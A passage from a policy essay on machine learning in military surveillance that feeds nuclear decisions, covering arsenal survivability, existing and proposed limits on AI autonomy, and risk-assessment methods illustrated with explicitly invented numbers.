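| 100 launchers, 95% average success (invented numbers) | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| Each launcher's fate is independent | 5 | 0.6% |
| One misunderstanding affects all launchers | 5 | 33% |

Looking at the same evidence, a cautious attacker could worry about the 41 surviving launchers while a cautious defender worries about the one-in-three chance of losing everything. The attacker also has to know how many launchers exist, because a model that finds 99 of 100 known launchers is no help against another 20 that nobody has counted.

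### How fear changes nuclear forces

A government that fears a disarming strike has several ways to protect itself, but each can make a crisis more dangerous. It can send its launchers out of their garrisons earlier, but Fetter and Sankaran point out that a rival who detects the preparations may see a last chance to attack before the launchers disappear. The government can also let local commanders launch if they lose contact with the capital. This makes destroying command posts less useful, but it also means more people can start a nuclear war by mistake. Building more weapons takes longer and encourages the rival to do the same. Planning to launch under attack makes a false warning much more dangerous.

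Horowitz (2026) argues that governments that doubt their nuclear weapons would survive an attack may also take more risks with automation, while acknowledging that the age of AI is still in its early stages. If one state gets better at tracking its rival's nuclear forces, the rival could therefore automate more of its own nuclear system.

All of this can happen even if the tracking doesn't work. A government can watch its rival launch satellites, but it can't test the software that analyses the images. The rival has good reason to keep a successful system secret, because the government would change how it disguises its forces if it found out. New missiles and submarines also take years to build, so the government may prepare for what its rival might be able to do in ten or 20 years.

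The attacker may also be wrong. The Air Force program that was right a quarter of the time reported high confidence in its answers. If leaders believed such a confidence estimate in a crisis, they might think a disarming strike would succeed when it would fail. The danger would be greatest with a system that had performed well in every test but failed in war, because leaders would trust it most.

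Surveillance can also reassure governments. If a satellite regularly shows most launchers parked in their garrisons, governments have less reason to fear a surprise attack. Fetter and Sankaran expect better observation to help verify arms control agreements and reduce the worst-case guesses that drive arms races. But an attacker can use the same pictures to locate the launchers.

### Stopping missiles before launch

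Military planners describe a missile attack as a timeline that runs from left to right, so "left of launch" means anything done before the missile flies. Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that it is part of a broader approach called "missile defeat", which ranges from preventing the spread of missiles to intercepting them in flight, and includes cyberattacks and electronic attack. General Glen VanHerck, who led NORAD, told GovCIO Media & Research that early information would let leaders pick up the phone, issue a public message or move troops before a bomber took off or a submarine fired. A state could also act more aggressively, by sabotaging a missile's command network or destroying its launcher.

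The United States openly wants more of these options. A Pentagon witness told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the department was putting more emphasis on cyber, electronic warfare and directed energy (such as lasers) for use both before and after launch. In slides about Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence, the Pentagon called for connecting "any sensor" to "any shooter" and for joining up work before and after launch, including early collection and sharing of intelligence (Defense One, 2025).

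Public accounts only partly document AI's role in these operations. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program to Find Hidden Nuclear Missiles* describes a secret Pentagon research effort, revealed by Reuters in 2018, to use AI to anticipate the launch of a nuclear-capable missile and to track and target mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. US Northern Command has also tested machine learning to spot early signs of an attack, such as troops gathering near a border. A specialist quoted in ISS Tracker's *Countering missile threats 'left of launch'* (2026) predicted that combining AI and language models with human intelligence and physics models will be critical for processing data on possible threats. The public accounts describe AI that helps people find missiles and predict launches, and none shows software deciding to attack a missile.

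Acting before launch also requires predicting what the enemy intends, which neither models nor human analysts do reliably. If the prediction is wrong, an attack meant to prevent a nuclear launch could cause one. A state that wants to use a cyber operation to disable a missile at short notice probably also has to break into the enemy's network well beforehand, which could alarm the enemy if it discovered the intrusion.

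North Korea has relatively few missiles, so stopping some of them before launch would make missile defence much easier. American planners can reasonably see this as protection against a dangerous government. But Russia and China can see that the same sensors and software might work against them, and they would find it very hard to verify an assurance that the system is meant for North Korea.

### Whether retaliatory forces will survive

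Political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending. Mutually assured destruction means that each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that they renewed the warning 17 years later. They argue that better sensors and more accurate weapons are making it harder for nuclear forces to hide.

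Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, introduces a group of articles on this dispute and reaches the opposite conclusion for the major powers. He thinks American prospects of limiting the damage from nuclear retaliation are "poor and declining". He notes that during the Cold War the side that wanted to retaliate had lasting advantages. It could build many warheads, harden its silos and hide submarines fairly easily, and missile defences couldn't keep up. Because a few dozen surviving warheads, or at most the low hundreds, would have been enough to cause catastrophic damage, an attacker had to destroy almost the entire force.

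MacDonald's results support Glaser on mobile missiles. He found that radar tracking was vulnerable to several countermeasures that were cheap or already available, so he thought it unlikely to undermine the missiles' survival. Fetter and Sankaran similarly expect a technologically advanced country to offset any weakness that machine learning creates. Part of their case is now weaker, because they cite a 2020 study as evidence that continued progress in deep learning is unsustainable, and models have improved a great deal since. But better models still can't detect a launcher through a tunnel roof or reduce the area of ocean that has to be searched for submarines.

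AI could also change the contest by speeding up research. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a country with a large lead in AI might become able to disarm its rivals without suffering devastating retaliation. If AI helped that country quickly design better sensors, weapons and defences, its rivals might not develop countermeasures in time. The historical record can't rule this out, because no country has had such a lead. But the leading country would still have to build and launch satellites and produce weapons, and much of that would be visible. Its rivals could respond with decoys and extra missiles, which don't require the best AI.

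In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a November 2025 interview, Lalwani and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment take the middle position that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence but could still spur arms races and riskier nuclear postures. This seems right on the present evidence. Glaser's argument is mainly about whether the major powers could retaliate. Those powers could be safe from a disarming strike and still prepare against one in dangerous ways.

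### Why smaller arsenals are more exposed

A country with only ten launchers is much more vulnerable. If an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance that none survives is about 60 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for a country with 100. If the chance of destroying each launcher rises to 99 per cent, the chance that none of the ten survives is about 90 per cent. Even in the 95 per cent case, an American president might refuse to accept a 40 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation, but the country's own leader would hardly feel safe with a 60 per cent chance of losing every launcher.

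SIPRI names India, Pakistan and North Korea as states with smaller and less varied forces, and expects larger arsenals to remain relatively secure. Variety matters because an attacker who has learned to track launchers still has to deal with submarines and silos. North Korea is also less than a hundredth the size of Russia, so an attacker has far less ground to search. But it has mountains and tunnels, and Fetter and Sankaran think Russia or China might help it fool American software.

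The two sides in the dispute disagree less on this point than they seem to. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) summarises the pessimists as believing that only the largest and most sophisticated arsenals will remain survivable, and Glaser's argument concerns major powers. States with smaller, less sophisticated arsenals have the most reason to worry and are least able to afford more submarines, better disguises or reliable warning systems. They may find it cheaper to disperse their weapons early or to delegate the authority to launch them.

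### Chinese and Russian views

When China's nuclear arsenal was still small, the Chinese analyst Li (2007) studied whether the DF-31, a mobile Chinese missile, could survive an American attack. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, he doubted that the space radar the United States was then proposing could track the missiles persistently. But he concluded that their survival still wasn't guaranteed, because the United States had so many nuclear weapons. A country with enough warheads can attack a large area without knowing exactly where each launcher is.

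China has since been expanding its nuclear forces. SIPRI, assessing China's motives from outside, thinks one probable reason is concern about whether these forces could survive advanced American conventional weapons, which SIPRI expects to become increasingly autonomous. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, thinks the expansion has turned a nuclear order led by two powers into a more volatile one with three.

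Russia and China expressed a similar fear in a joint statement in February 2022. The statement, quoted by Fetter and Sankaran, denounced American plans to combine global missile defence with precise non-nuclear weapons for "disarming strikes". It is diplomatic criticism of a rival, so it doesn't show how vulnerable either government privately believes its forces are.

Many Russian strategists also expect escalation to be deliberate, according to the 2017 Carnegie volume. If American software began to find Russian launchers during a conventional war, officers who think this way would probably see it as preparation for a disarming strike rather than a by-product of the search for ordinary targets. They might do so even if the Americans who bought the software had never considered using it for such a strike.

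## Restricting autonomy in entangled systems

Software that tracks Russian launchers can't fire a nuclear weapon, and neither could the model that mistook six cranes for launchers. Yet most official limits on AI in the nuclear field concern only the decision to launch. The argument for setting limits earlier, in surveillance, has five steps:

1. Nuclear decisions draw on surveillance that also serves conventional war.
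2. Errors in that surveillance can therefore reach nuclear decisions.
3. Testing can't rule out rare failures in machine-learning software.
4. The worst result of such a failure is nuclear war.
5. Limits meant for nuclear systems should therefore extend to the surveillance that feeds them.

Shanahan comes close to this view. He wants governments to examine AI in every conventional sensor, intelligence system and network that touches nuclear decisions, and he thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle, which is to hold back when an action might be catastrophic. But he doesn't want to halt adoption. He would accept outright prohibitions only where a thorough evaluation showed that the combined effects of AI were bad enough, which is much weaker than the fifth step.

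### Where the argument can break

The commanders responsible have told the Senate that American nuclear decisions draw on shared surveillance, and hardly anyone disputes it. How much AI already shapes that surveillance is less clear. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thought it "all but certain" that AI would arrive indirectly through neighbouring systems. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems. According to Shanahan, even the fullest official descriptions leave out the conventional networks and sensors that connect to them.

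The claim that errors spread from conventional to nuclear systems is easier to dispute. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would neither hand the nuclear decision to a machine nor blindly follow its advice. This is plausible for a recommendation to launch, but much less reassuring for a description of what the enemy is doing, because a president can distrust a machine's judgement only if he knows a machine made it. In the bridge example, the nuclear headquarters assumed the false report was the army's own intelligence.

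If a program makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that it misjudges fewer than 1 launch in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 launches without an error. Even if the crews at Buckley saw 20 missiles in each of three shifts a day, that would take nearly 14 years. None of those launches would be part of the large nuclear attack that the program most needs to recognise.

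Some legislators are more optimistic about testing. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed a bill in June 2026 that would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). Such a threshold could work for a drone that engineers can fly thousands of times, but nobody could run the tests needed to show that nuclear warning no longer requires oversight.

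However, nobody can rule out rare failures in people or older software either, as the faulty chip of 1980 showed. This weakens the case for treating machine learning as uniquely dangerous, and gives states a reason not to depend on any single source. Machine learning makes that harder, because several sources may contain the same trained model without anyone noticing.

The scale of a nuclear war is not enough to justify restricting autonomy, because a restriction could also contribute to one. A government that had banned a learned model would be in more danger during a false alarm that the model would have exposed. The precautionary principle is little help when either restricting or allowing autonomy might lead to nuclear war.

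The last step is the hardest to defend as it stands. The main limit governments have accepted for nuclear systems is that a human must decide to launch. Extending this rule to surveillance would change nothing, because surveillance software doesn't launch anything. A limit on autonomy wouldn't have corrected the label at the bridge, but it could have stopped the fusion program from merging the two reports without anyone's approval. The argument therefore supports restricting how a model's output moves towards nuclear command, but not keeping learned models out of surveillance altogether.

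### What governments have promised

In a July 2022 working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). Cotton later used almost the same words before the Senate. The word "informing" could extend the promise to surveillance, but the three governments didn't mention AI or explain which actions are "critical".

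The United States put the same sentence into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it before launching the declaration that November, after consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". The sentence appeared again in September 2024, in the Blueprint for Action of REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI. More than 60 countries, including France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States, endorsed the non-binding text. China attended the summit but didn't endorse the text.

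Two months later, China did agree to something narrower, when President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping stressed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording does not cover anything that informs the decision. According to AI Frontiers, the two leaders agreed to this easily because neither would ever have considered the alternative. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, introduces the agreement as "only the starting point".

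The UN General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on military AI is broader but less specific. It calls for compliance with international law and for discussions among governments, companies and researchers. Su and colleagues don't count it among the few initiatives that address nuclear weapons directly.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 states had not clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight. Some states may take oversight to mean that a person must approve each action (a human "in the loop"), and others that a person supervises the system and can stop it ("on the loop"). Kimball wrote in September 2026 that there were still no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms.

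American law has followed the "executing" half of the 2022 promise. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Congress named three: the functioning of weapons, the validation of orders, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The section, as given in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, contains no penalties, tests or reporting duties. Congress also described AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early-warning networks. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, reads it as allowing AI in early warning itself.

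The fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, doesn't seem to have changed this. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* lists no rule on AI among the act's notable nuclear provisions. The provisions that LawAI, a legal research group, considers most important for AI are general ones, such as a framework for assessing models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons.

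For fiscal 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed banning the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It didn't adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The House passed a different bill in July that would set up a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme would presumably cover errors in surveillance software. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

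Gillibrand's own bill would cover more surveillance than any of these. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Pentagon to treat "intelligence fusion" for lethal operations as a high-consequence use of AI. An official at least as senior as an under secretary would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested the system realistically, documented its known failures, prepared a fallback and arranged to keep records. The software at the bridge would qualify as high-consequence if the army used it to choose targets. It is less clear whether software that only warns would qualify, because the bill's definition mentions uses related to nuclear command, but the list of categories that the defense secretary must designate covers only nuclear target selection and launch.

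The Pentagon last updated its rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, in 2023. It requires a review of autonomous weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Arms Control Association notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive concerns weapon systems, so a model that only labels satellite pictures appears to fall outside it.

| Rule or proposal | What it covers | Does it reach surveillance? | Status |
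|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Possibly, depending on what "critical" means | Political promise |
| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | The same | The same | Non-binding |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Political statement |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Weapon functions, validation of orders, execution of decisions | No | US policy in law |
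| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Autonomy in weapons | Apparently only as part of a weapon | Pentagon rule |
| Senate committee's draft, fiscal 2027 | The decision to launch or detonate | The nuclear ban doesn't | Not law as of mid-November 2026 |
| Gillibrand's bill, 2026 | Nuclear targeting and launch; intelligence for lethal operations | Yes, if it supports targeting | Proposal |

### Limits on what happens to a model's output

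Specialists who find these rules too narrow have been slow to say what should be added. European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* calls existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot" and describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The partners plan to draw up a menu of specific policies, test them in tabletop exercises for the American system, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether they would work there. Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* promises the same "comprehensive menu", but neither description names any of the policies yet.

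The most obvious restriction is to ban any automatic path from a model's output to an alert or a strike. At the bridge, this would have required someone to approve the merged report before it left the army headquarters. In missile warning, the rule would have to treat users differently, because making an air-defence crew wait for approval could kill soldiers. A better rule would give the crew the alert at once but require a person to approve it before it changed the readiness of nuclear forces. Requiring that approval might have kept the airborne command post in the Pacific on the ground in June 1980.

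Approval achieves little if the officer sees only the map that the software has drawn. A stricter rule would require someone to check the raw data, such as the original photograph, and this would probably have been enough at the bridge. Checking every alert this way would be impractical. The hypothetical satellite model in the earlier example raised 10,094 alerts in a million observations, which would take an analyst about 250 hours to check at 90 seconds each. Checking only the reports sent to a nuclear headquarters would take half an hour a day if there were 20 of them daily.

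Raw data is harder to use in missile warning, because an untrained person can't interpret a heat reading and even a trained one needs software to display it. Confirmation there would require an operator to examine the signal before seeing the classifier's label.

Labelling machine-made judgements would be even easier. Shanahan thinks staff should, at a minimum, disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. But a rule that applied only to nuclear staffs would miss the summary in the bridge example, which an army officer produced. A useful label would stay with the claim from one report to the next and show which model made it, what data the model was trained on, and whether a person had checked the original image. An officer could then see that two sightings of the launchers came from models trained on the same images, so the second added little confirmation.

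However, labels don't correct errors, and if every report carries one, people will stop reading the labels. Software would have to use them too, for example by not raising a confidence score when both sources share a model.

The fourth possibility is an independent warning channel that contains no machine learning. Strategic Air Command's direct feed from the satellites served as an independent channel in 1980, when equipment at NORAD was faulty. Today, such a channel would run rule-based software on the same sensor signals and send the result to the command posts by a separate route. It would help if a learned classifier falsely reported launches, but it would not help with the mistake at the bridge.

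Officers would also need a rule for when the two channels disagree. If they could treat an attack as real only when both channels agreed, they would reject more false alarms but might also reject a real attack that the older software couldn't follow, such as one by a manoeuvring glider. It would probably be wiser to keep the warning in place but delay any change in nuclear readiness while people looked at the signals.

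The last of the five limits concerns attacks, and is the only one that restricts autonomy as most people understand the term. A state could forbid its autonomous weapons and cyber tools from attacking an adversary's nuclear weapons, warning sensors or command links unless a person had approved the specific target. Kimball similarly suggests technical talks on automated firebreaks that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He claims that India used autonomous weapons against nuclear-related infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan, but gives no details of the weapons or the target. Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers is better documented, and might have complied with the human-approval rule because people had chosen the targets in advance.

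The rule is fairly practical for fixed sites, because planners know where the large warning radars are and can program a weapon to avoid them. It is much harder to apply to mobile launchers. An autonomous drone can't detect whether the missile on a dual-capable launcher carries a nuclear warhead, so the rule would have to protect every launcher of that type, including those firing conventional missiles at the drone's own side. A launcher could also drive away while the drone waited for approval. This limit would meet the most resistance, probably because an army would give up a real advantage by accepting it.

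### Separating the systems instead

A state could also try to remove the overlap by giving the nuclear mission its own satellites, networks and analysts. An enemy in a conventional war would then have less reason to attack them, and if it attacked anyway, its intention would be easier to judge. Limits on a model's output can't achieve this, because a shared satellite remains a useful conventional target however carefully officers check reports.

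Separating nuclear from conventional systems has drawbacks besides its cost and the enemy's inability to confirm it. If a satellite used only for nuclear warning suddenly stopped transmitting, officers might find it harder to believe that debris or a broken part could be the cause. Separation also doesn't prevent errors that start within the nuclear warning system itself, such as the false attack warning at NORAD in November 1979.

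Intelligence is the hardest part to separate. The analyst who follows an enemy's dual-capable launchers for the army is also most likely to notice that their crews are handling nuclear warheads. A nuclear staff that refused the army's reports would not be misled by the false launchers at the bridge, but it would also know less in the days before a real attack. It would need its own analysts to watch the same dual-capable launchers, probably using the same photographs and perhaps the same commercial model.

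Separation is therefore most useful for communications, where the nuclear mission needs little capacity and the United States has already begun to divide its satellites. In surveillance, restricting how reports move costs less and preserves more of the information. The independent warning channel is a compromise, with separate software and a separate route but shared use of the expensive sensors.

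### Speed, rivals and verification

Military critics can fairly object that every check takes time. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a president had 12 minutes to decide, and a 90-second look at the raw signal would take an eighth of that. A missile from a nearby submarine might leave no time for the check. But the objection is weak for intelligence reports that arrive hours or days before any launch, and the error at the bridge involved this kind of report. The army could also keep using its own alerts without delay, because only the copy sent to the nuclear headquarters would be delayed.

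Rivals may not accept the same limits. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes a competition in which the United States, China and Russia are rapidly integrating AI into their nuclear infrastructure without agreeing on what human control means in practice. The public evidence for Russia and China is limited, but even if the description is right, a Chinese refusal to label machine-made reports would give the United States no reason to leave its own unlabelled, since the label protects American officers from American mistakes. The same applies to checking raw data and keeping an independent channel. Only the limit on autonomous attacks gives the other side a military benefit, so a government might reasonably want something in return for accepting it.

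Verifying such a bargain would be very hard. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't tell by looking at a console whether its software includes an approval step, and an update can remove that step in minutes. No state would let a rival examine its warning system's code, because the code would reveal how to deceive the system. Kimball wants independent audits and regular reports from military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states begin by identifying which attributes of AI systems they find destabilizing, and set easy near-term goals. These measures might build some confidence, but they wouldn't expose a government determined to cheat.

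Checking one's own side is easier. Congress's auditors examined NORAD's warning computers after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. They could also check whether an analyst actually opens the photograph. The Senate committee's draft would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that autonomous weapons and military AI work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

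Officials would also have to decide which systems the limits cover. According to Su, Wan and colleagues, China uses the term for nuclear command, control and communications mainly for software and applications, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness and planning. A treaty that referred only to "nuclear command systems" could therefore mean different things to the two governments. Even within one country, a list of covered systems would either omit the army's image software or include most of military intelligence.

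It may work better to base the limits on where a report is going. The army could label vehicles however it liked, but a report would need a source label and a human check once someone sent it to a nuclear commander or entered it in a database used for nuclear planning. This rule would miss some information, because officers also talk on the telephone and remember what they have seen on other screens. It would still cover ordinary written summaries, and nobody would have to decide whether a drone camera is a nuclear system.

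The remaining worry is that restrictions would prevent improvements in safety. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes opportunities in planning, predictive maintenance and nuclear surety, which means keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. Shanahan thinks AI can add clear value with minimal risk for warhead safety and security. He also acknowledges that better early warning could be stabilizing, but expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in launching.

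How much a state would lose depends on which restriction it chose. None of the five limits would stop engineers from using AI to predict when a missile part will fail, or analysts from using it to search photographs of forty bases. A complete ban on machine learning in warning and surveillance would stop that search. It would also prevent the state from using machine learning to check the older software, including a check that might have detected a false alarm.

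## Assessing costs, benefits and risks before deployment

A learned model can cause a false alarm or expose one, so someone has to estimate which is more likely before deploying it. An army buying image software normally checks whether it finds vehicles, whether soldiers can work with it and what it costs. The model that mistook cranes for launchers could pass all these checks, because a false alert means only a wasted drone flight to the army.

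### What an ordinary assessment misses

When a surveillance system is entangled, assessors have to find out who ends up using its output, because the contract names only the customer. During an exercise, they could plant a harmless, marked report in the network and see which headquarters it reaches and whether its wording has changed. In the bridge case, this test would have shown that reports reached the nuclear headquarters and that the word "probable" was dropped on the way.

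The nuclear users should then help judge the system, because they can tolerate fewer false reports than the army and may use the reports in ways the army never considered. Participants in a February 2025 workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists raised this concern about entanglement, that staffs would use AI models for unintended purposes. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) recommended new testing and fresh authorization before a support tool moves into riskier work, and listed image sorting among the lower-risk uses to try first. The recommendations are compatible, but image sorting stays low-risk only if somebody notices when the results start going to a nuclear staff.

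Assessors also have to consider how an adversary may react, even if the software works perfectly. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study by Hersman, Younis and colleagues for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a state that flies a surveillance drone over its rival's territory. The rival may take the flight for preparation to attack and shoot the drone down, and the first state must then accept the loss or escalate. Adversaries may also adapt over time. Saltini expects that a state whose forces become easier to detect might develop ways to deceive its rival's AI or step up cyberattacks against it. An assessment done before deployment may therefore be out of date a year later.

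In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) count a botched attempt to use nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances as a risk, alongside accidental or unauthorized use. By the same logic, assessors should count missed attacks as well as false alarms. If they counted only false alarms, they would always prefer a less sensitive sensor, however many real attacks it missed. McDonnell and colleagues also find that using AI to improve non-nuclear forces could raise or lower nuclear risk, depending on who uses it and how. Most surveillance software belongs in this category, so officials have to assess it case by case, not by type.

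Finally, there may be a safer way than AI to get the same benefit. The Federation's workshop report recommends comparing AI with changes in doctrine or organisation and with simpler technical upgrades. An army overwhelmed by satellite images might do nearly as well by hiring ten more analysts, so the assessment should include the cost of hiring them.

### Four proposals

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a memo by a policy fellow, has the most detailed plan for who would do the work in the United States. STRATCOM, the research agency DARPA, the agency that looks after nuclear warheads and two Pentagon policy offices would write the framework. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office would then apply it with STRATCOM. Assessors would measure how often a model makes things up when given data like that it will process in service.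 They would also observe operators using it while tired, distracted or under pressure, and stage attacks on it to see how the software and its operators behaved.

These tests would have suited the army's image software at the bridge well, but the framework wouldn't apply to it because the memo covers only nuclear command systems and the upkeep of warheads. The memo also sets no pass mark, so officials could complete every test without knowing whether the results were good enough.

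Saltini's assessment includes intelligence and conventional systems outside nuclear command and control that could influence nuclear decisions. She would assess three things together: the model's own weaknesses, the place where it is used, and the human control and backups around it. For example, a vision model that nobody can inspect or verify would be very risky in early warning, but the same kind of model could be beneficial if engineers had largely fixed its weaknesses and other systems backed it up. Her threshold is that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences. No system that informs nuclear decisions could literally meet this threshold, with or without AI, because nobody can guarantee that a failure will never be catastrophic. The threshold works better as a design rule that no single failure should be enough to cause a catastrophe.

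In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that the United States and China agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, and then set a measurable limit, such as keeping the chance of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. Each state could choose how to stay under the limit. They compare this with a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or an automatic device opens it. The advantage is that the limit would still apply after the technology changed. They argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

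However, the limit is harder to apply to entanglement than to a technical accident. If a president misreads the loss of a satellite and deliberately orders a strike, it is unclear whether that counts as an accidental launch. Saltini and Pan also write of "inadvertent" launches and escalation, which suggests they would count it, but a treaty would have to settle this.

The CSIS study by Hersman and colleagues rates 28 surveillance and counter-surveillance technologies without using numbers. It applies eight risk factors, such as whether a technology must intrude on another state's territory or networks, whether an enemy can easily disable it, and whether it serves both nuclear and conventional missions (dual use). This method is quick and makes assessors think about how the other side would react. But the study lists dual use as a main risk for radar imaging and constellations of small satellites,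 and not for the AI software that analyses images from such sensors. For that software, with Project Maven as the example, the main risks listed are "predictive" and "vulnerable". Rating each technology separately can therefore hide the entanglement, and assessors would do better to rate the whole chain, from the sensor to the last person who reads the analysis.

| Proposal | What assessors would measure | Who would decide | Does it reach surveillance outside nuclear command? |
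|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists memo | False output, overreliance by operators, resistance to attack | The Pentagon's AI office and STRATCOM | No |
| Saltini | The model, where it is used, human control and backups | Nuclear-armed states, through agreed thresholds | Yes |
| Saltini and Pan | Yearly probability of an accidental launch | Each state, against an agreed limit | Yes, if it adjoins nuclear command |
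| Hersman and colleagues | Eight risk factors | Nobody in particular; it is a tool for analysts | Yes |

None of the four weighs the nuclear risk against the conventional benefit and the cost. A limit on accidental launches would rule out a very useful system that slightly exceeded it and allow a useless one that stayed below it.

### An invented case

Suppose a regional military command wants to add machine learning to its surveillance network. The software would detect vehicles in satellite and drone images and fuse the results with radar tracks. A simple rule for the decision is:

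Net benefit = conventional benefit + nuclear risk removed − nuclear risk added − cost

To add these up, the assessors express everything in expected lives per year. The numbers here are invented. The chance of war with a nuclear-armed enemy is 2 per cent a year, and in such a war the software would save 3,000 lives through better warning, so the conventional benefit is 60 lives a year. Clearer tracks would also help officers recognise some false nuclear alarms, which lowers the yearly probability of nuclear war by 5 in 10 million. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, that saves another 50 lives a year. The software costs $40 million a year, and the command could have saved about four lives a year by spending that money on something else, such as medical evacuation.

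The benefits minus the cost therefore come to 106 lives a year. Whether the command should go ahead depends on how much nuclear risk the software adds.

| Added yearly probability of nuclear war | Expected deaths a year | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 96 lives saved |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 6 lives saved |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 894 lives lost |

Buying the software would be an excellent decision in the first row of the table and a terrible one in the last, but nobody could tell from observing events which row is correct. If the annual probability of nuclear war were already 1 in 1,000, even the largest increase in the table would be only 1 per cent of that.

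The choice of whose lives to count also matters. A defence ministry that counted only its own citizens would use a much lower figure than 100 million and might approve the software in the last row too. Most of the people it left out would live in countries with no say in the decision.

### Where one in a million could come from

Assessors can't observe such a probability, but they can break it down with an event tree, which starts with a failure and assigns a probability to each step that might follow. Saltini and Pan sketch one that starts with an AI system producing made-up threat data and then branches on whether backup systems or human operators correct it. For the regional network, one branch might look like this.

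| Step (each assumes the one before) | Invented probability | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| War with a nuclear-armed enemy in a given year | 2% | No |
| A false report of launchers reaches the nuclear headquarters | 40% | Partly, in trials |
| Nobody corrects it before commanders raise nuclear readiness | 10% | Partly, in exercises |
| The enemy takes this for preparation to attack and readies its own weapons | 1% | No |
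| The crisis ends in nuclear war | 10% | No |

Multiplying the five figures gives 8 in 10 million a year. In a second branch, the software works well, and the enemy realises that its launchers are being found and lets junior officers decide when to fire. If the assessors put the probability of that branch at 2 in 10 million a year, the total is one in a million, the middle row of the previous table.

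Critics can object that these figures are made up, and that multiplying guesses only makes them look scientific. They would be right about the total. If the last two steps in the first branch were each wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, expected deaths from that branch could be anywhere from 9 to 720 a year. An official would therefore mislead a minister by saying that the network would save exactly six lives a year.

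The tree is more reliable for comparing two versions of the same system. Suppose the command requires an analyst to look at the original image before any report goes to the nuclear headquarters, and that this lowers the third figure from 10 to 1 per cent. The first branch falls to a tenth of its size, whatever the true probabilities of the other steps. With the invented figures, the added risk drops from 100 expected deaths a year to 28, and the net benefit rises from 6 lives to 78, before paying for the analyst's time. The second branch stays at 20 deaths because checking images doesn't reassure an enemy who knows his launchers are easy to find.

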